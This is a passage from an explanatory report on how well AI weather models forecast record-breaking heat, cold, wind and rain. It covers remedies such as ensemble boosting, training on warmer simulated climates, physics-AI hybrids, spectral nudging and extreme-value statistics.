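| WeatherNext 2, wind | AI ensemble | AI ensemble | – |

The deterministic rows show errors in two-day forecasts of observed records. The ensemble rows compare AI ensembles with the raw IFS ensemble and also take false alarms into account.

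The cold result is more robust than the heat result. For cold, ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble on HRES-fc0 even though it was trained only on ERA5, and WeatherNext 2 beat the ensemble on ERA5 even though it was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Both results held at every lead time and at every threshold up to two standard deviations beyond the old record. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models generally can't forecast beyond the local range of past data.

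HRES's lead on heat and cold records reverses when only the reference data used to measure error changes, so it does not safely support an argument about extrapolation. Its lead on wind records is better support, though that result comes from deterministic models and from cases selected by outcome.

Both gridded columns still take the old records from ERA5, which may put the IFS ensemble at a disadvantage. Only the station test replaces ERA5 in all three roles. Extending it to cold and wind would show whether the rankings in the other rows depend on ERA5.

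## Remedies and what they reveal about the cause

Zhang and colleagues suggest three ways to improve AI forecasts of record-breaking weather: adding simulated extremes to the training data, combining neural networks with physical equations, and using extreme-value statistics. Each remedy addresses a different weakness, so trying it also tests the explanation. In their November review, Messori and colleagues say that training on warmer simulated climates and adding physical constraints are largely untested for unprecedented weather, so most of the evidence is indirect.

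### Ensemble boosting

A climate model that runs for long enough will produce heatwaves hotter than any on record, but most of the computing time goes to simulating ordinary weather. Ensemble boosting avoids much of that computation. Researchers pick a heatwave from an existing simulation and restart the model many times from a week or two before the peak, each time with a tiny change to the starting state. The runs diverge, and some end up hotter than the original.

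Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, used the method to ask whether anyone could have foreseen the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021. None of their 930 simulated years from one climate model, CESM2, had a heatwave there as extreme as the real one, relative to the model's usual variability. The team then restarted the model 5 to 21 days before the peaks of five strong heatwaves, at least 100 times for each starting day, changing the humidity by no more than a rounding error. The hottest new versions were 1.1–4.5 °C hotter than the originals, and in four of the five cases they surpassed the real heatwave. The team estimates that this took 80–98% less computing than finding such events in longer simulations.

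If missing examples cause the AI models' bias on records, a network trained on boosted heatwaves should underestimate real ones less. Zhang and colleagues cite the FourCastNet experiment as a promising sign, because the network did much better when its training data included strong cyclones. But those cyclones came from ERA5, so the experiment doesn't show that simulated ones would help as much.

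Even a clear improvement could mislead, because adding extremes changes how often they occur in the training data. In the earlier example of an August afternoon that could reach 34, 38 or 42 °C, the conditional mean was 37.2 °C. If developers add only the hottest boosted runs until all three outcomes are equally common in training, the mean rises to 38 °C. The network's error on the hottest afternoons shrinks by 0.8 °C, although it has learned nothing new about heat. Its forecasts are also now 0.8 °C too warm on average.

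Keeping all the boosted runs, including the mild ones, would avoid most of this problem. A careful experiment would also include a second network trained on an equal amount of ordinary weather from the same climate model, and measure false alarms as well as missed records.

Boosted heatwaves could also serve as test cases. Wessel and colleagues suggest using large climate-model ensembles or rare-event simulations to check whether AI models can forecast extremes that never happened. These simulations would provide far more cases than the 28 extreme heat cases of 2022, and the true temperatures would be known exactly. But an AI model trained on ERA5 would be at some disadvantage, because the simulated climate would differ from the one it learned.

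### Errors inherited from the simulator

A network trained on simulations also learns their errors. CESM2 slightly exaggerates how much hot spells in the Pacific Northwest vary from year to year. The boosting experiments suggest that the Chicago region could have a heatwave 6–7 °C hotter than any observed there. Fischer and colleagues urge great caution about this result because it comes from one model. If that model dries the soil too quickly in extreme heat, all its boosted heatwaves may be too hot, and there are no observations of such heat to check them against.

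Climate models are also coarse. CESM2's grid spacing is about 1°, four times GraphCast's. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (Effenberger, Roemer and colleagues, 2026) added detail to 3,600 boosted heatwaves around Paris by matching them to 8,000 summers that a neural network generated for the 2030s. These summers covered the range of the most extreme boosted events. The network had trained on simulations that ran to 2089 under high emissions, so its training data included a much hotter climate than that of the 2030s.

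Errors inherited from ERA5 can considerably degrade rainfall forecasts. ERA5's rainfall depends heavily on approximate formulas for clouds and storms, and has too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model trained on satellite observations*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained the ensemble version of AIFS on satellite rainfall estimates, keeping the same architecture and loss function. They called the new version Laxmi.

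| Frequency of heavy rain in forecasts, relative to satellite estimates | Laxmi | AIFS ensemble | IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 mm a day | 68% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Above 100 mm a day | 38% | not given | 17% |
| Above 300 mm a day | none | not given | about 10% |

Changing the rainfall training data more than doubled how often the model forecast more than 50 mm a day, so much of the original shortfall came from what AIFS had learned from ERA5 rather than from an inability to go beyond it. The comparison favours Laxmi because the satellite estimates it trained on also served as the reference, which makes its failure above 300 mm more striking. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the IFS remains essential for forecasting the heaviest rain.

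### Training on warmer climates

Training on simulations of warmer climates could turn some extrapolation into interpolation. Beucler and colleagues describe tests of this idea with the AI climate model ACE2. One version, trained on simulations with present, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, reproduced a simulation with tripled carbon dioxide, including the frequency of extreme rain.

The same version failed when carbon dioxide quadrupled suddenly. In its training data, high carbon dioxide had always come with warm oceans, and its atmosphere warmed to the new level within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed to match. This violated conservation of energy. A later version was also trained on simulations in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature varied separately. It handled such cases better despite having about 25% fewer training samples, so the variety of the examples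 mattered more than their number.

This is good evidence that missing examples can cause errors and that simulations can supply those examples. But it concerns the response to carbon dioxide, which matters little in a three-day forecast. Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests establish fidelity "to the reference, not to Earth".

Neural networks can learn very rare weather from a simulator that produces enough examples of it. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a physics-based model with a 3 km grid. Its rain and wind closely match that model's up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds. It improved on earlier versions partly because of changes to how the data are sampled and the errors weighted during training. This suggests that some of the trouble with extremes comes from how networks are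 trained, as well as from which events the data contain.

Some AI weather models are already trained on more than ERA5. Aurora was trained on a broad range of datasets, but its results on the records of 2022 were mixed. It also differs from the April models in size and design, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of the extra data. Beucler and colleagues report that adding datasets improved Aurora's forecasts of many variables, but that poorly matched datasets made some forecasts worse.

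Researchers can also create new extremes by altering simulations of real storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that can calculate how small changes to the starting state affect the outcome. They adjusted the starting state for Hurricane Fiona (2022) until the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and reached a central pressure over 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They list training data as a possible use, but the model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

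### A physical core with learned parts

Hybrid models test whether the missing ingredient is physics. NeuralGCM, developed at Google, solves the equations for the large-scale flow of air and uses a neural network for everything too small for its grid, such as clouds and turbulence:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \text{physics}(x) + \text{network}(x)$$

Developers train the two parts together. They run a forecast, compare it with ERA5, and trace the error back through the equations to the network's parameters.

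If a hybrid model predicted record-breaking weather much better than a pure AI model with the same training data, resolution and loss function, its physical equations would be the likely reason. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the hybrid's learned part may still have to extrapolate. In a record heatwave over dry soil, for example, the equations can correctly calculate how the hot air moves while the network miscalculates how much heat the ground gives off.

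Wessel and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's ensemble beat the IFS ensemble on heat extremes about 1.5 km above sea level, whether the forecasts were checked against ERA5 or HRES-fc0. But the archived forecasts don't include temperature near the ground, which is harder to forecast. The pure AI ensembles also beat the IFS ensemble in their own tests, so this result doesn't show that NeuralGCM's physical core was necessary.

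*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* reports that a NeuralGCM forecast of the 2021 heatwave, started ten days ahead, followed the observed temperatures until about day eight and then missed the heatwave. The model's hottest temperatures were also slightly too low in a 40-year simulation of the region. A physical core therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extreme heat, although ten days is a long lead time for any model.

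The developers of CliMA, a hybrid climate model, considered extrapolation when choosing which parts of the model should learn from data. Beucler and colleagues explain that the snow component can do so because today's range of latitudes and altitudes plausibly covers the snow conditions of a warmer world. This is the same idea as translocation. CliMA relies more on physical equations for clouds, because past data can't separate the effects of warming on them from those of carbon dioxide.

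Zhang and colleagues also mention physics-informed networks, which are trained with a penalty for breaking a physical law. The penalty might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones fairly well while violating a basic wind balance, and ACE2 made its carbon dioxide errors even though its design conserves dry air and balances the moisture budget.

### Steering a physical model with an AI forecast

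A different kind of hybrid runs a complete physics-based model and pulls its large-scale pattern towards an AI forecast. Meteorologists call this spectral nudging. In simplified form, the large-scale part of the model follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \text{physics}(x) + \frac{x_{\text{AI}} - x}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull. If the AI forecast is 2 °C warmer and $\tau$ is 12 hours, the extra term warms the model by about 0.17 °C per hour.

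In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, ECMWF's IFS follows AIFS only in patterns more than 2,000 km across. The physical equations determine the smaller features, including fronts and local peaks. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ensembles by pairing each physics-based member with an AI member.

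Messori and colleagues report some of the largest and most consistent gains in their review for hybrid forecasts, which combine AI and physics-based models. Nudging China's global physics-based model towards FuXi combined the physics-based model's skill at forecasting the intensity of rain and cyclones with FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks and large-scale patterns. In another study, a regional physics-based model used Pangu-Weather instead of the American global model for the weather at its borders. For the North China floods of July 2023, this increased the lead time of useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days to 8.5 days.

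The review also covers networks that correct the output of physics-based models. One such correction cut errors in wind gusts during storms in the northeastern United States by 47%, and others improved forecasts of heavy rain and extreme temperatures. But the review doesn't present any of its hybrid results as a test on record-breaking events. The heavy rain, strong winds and other extremes they cover may all lie within the range of past events, and Messori and colleagues warn that skill can still degrade in atypical conditions.

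The success of nudging suggests that AI models are better at placing large weather systems than at predicting the peaks within them. Either smoothing or a failure to extrapolate could explain this. A sharper test would compare the IFS's forecasts of record-breaking weather with and without nudging. Both versions produce single physical simulations on the same grid from the same starting state, which removes most of the problems with comparing HRES and GraphCast. If nudging improved ordinary forecasts but made short-range forecasts of records worse, the AI model's large-scale pattern would probably be wrong in unprecedented weather.

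### Fitting the tail

Extreme-value statistics offer a way to assign probabilities beyond the largest past value. Take the earlier generalized Pareto example, with 1% of afternoons above 38 °C, a scale of 1 °C and a shape of −0.2, and apply it to Augusts in the California cell. The chance of exceeding a temperature $x$ is then

$$P(X > x) = 0.01\,\big(1 - 0.2\,(x - 38)\big)^{5}$$

This gives 40 °C a chance of about 1 in 1,300, which is reasonable for the highest temperature in 1,209 afternoons over 39 Augusts. It gives 41 °C, which has never occurred there, a chance of about 1 in 9,800.

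The upper limit of 43 °C in this example is a real cap, but a fitted limit can be too low. Fischer and colleagues fitted a related distribution to the hottest five-day periods in the Pacific Northwest from 1950 to 2020 and estimated an upper limit of 33.6 °C for the region's average daily maximum. The 2021 heatwave exceeded that limit, so the fit implied that the event was impossible. Of the methods that allowed for warming, one still put the event far beyond once in 1,000 years, while another included it in the uncertainty range for a 1,000-year event.

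For a weather forecast, the tail also has to depend on current conditions, for example by shifting with the ensemble's average. The correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the IFS ensemble does this but predicted too many heat records. They suggest that the tail of its normal distribution is too heavy for record temperatures. A distribution with a negative shape parameter would have a lighter tail, so extreme-value methods are an obvious option to try here.

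If such a correction made a model's record probabilities reliable and useful, the model must already have distinguished record days from other hot days, and its main fault would have been converting that information into temperatures. If the correction failed on new data, either the model lacked that information or the fitted tail was wrong.

So far, researchers have combined these methods with AI mainly to study which extremes are possible. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) tested them on 10,560 years of weather from an AI climate model. The methods estimated very rare US heat and rainfall reliably, assuming the AI model imitates real weather well. The model also produced extremes beyond the range of its ERA5 training data, which is more evidence against a hard ceiling.

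*Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) made 7,424 AI forecasts of that summer. Across 30% of the globe, the AI heatwaves were more intense than those that extreme-value theory predicted from physics-based ensembles. Either the tails of the fitted distributions were too short there or the AI model was too hot, and one observed summer isn't enough to tell which.

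### Running both kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model, and one good reason to do so is that their errors differ. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimated strong low-level winds and ECMWF's model overestimated them, so combining the forecasts helped. Olivetti and others, also cited by Messori and colleagues, compared the economic value of HRES and AIFS for warnings of extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more extremes but raised more false alarms, so it was worth more where protection is cheap relative to the possible losses, and AIFS was worth more where protection is expensive.

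Weather services already use AI and physics-based models together. ECMWF runs its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. The US weather agency, NOAA, put an AI model called AIGFS into operation in December 2025. According to NOAA figures cited by Lee (2026) in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing resources that NOAA's physics-based global model uses. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that hurricane forecasters increasingly use AI. But NOAA also introduced a new physics-based model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, in autumn 2026. In Britain, the Met Office is developing an AI model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute.

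The AI models still depend on physics-based systems for most of their training data and starting states. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the data, starting states and benchmarks that AI forecasting relies on. ECMWF began bringing its observation-only prototype, AI-DOP, into real time in November 2026. Beucler and colleagues note that even such systems use observational products that involve some physical modelling.

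This dependence is a strong reason to maintain physics-based models but a weaker reason to run them two weeks ahead, because data assimilation needs only short forecasts and a reanalysis can use the same model. The case for the longer forecasts depends on whether they add something that AI ensembles miss, as the IFS still does for the heaviest rain.
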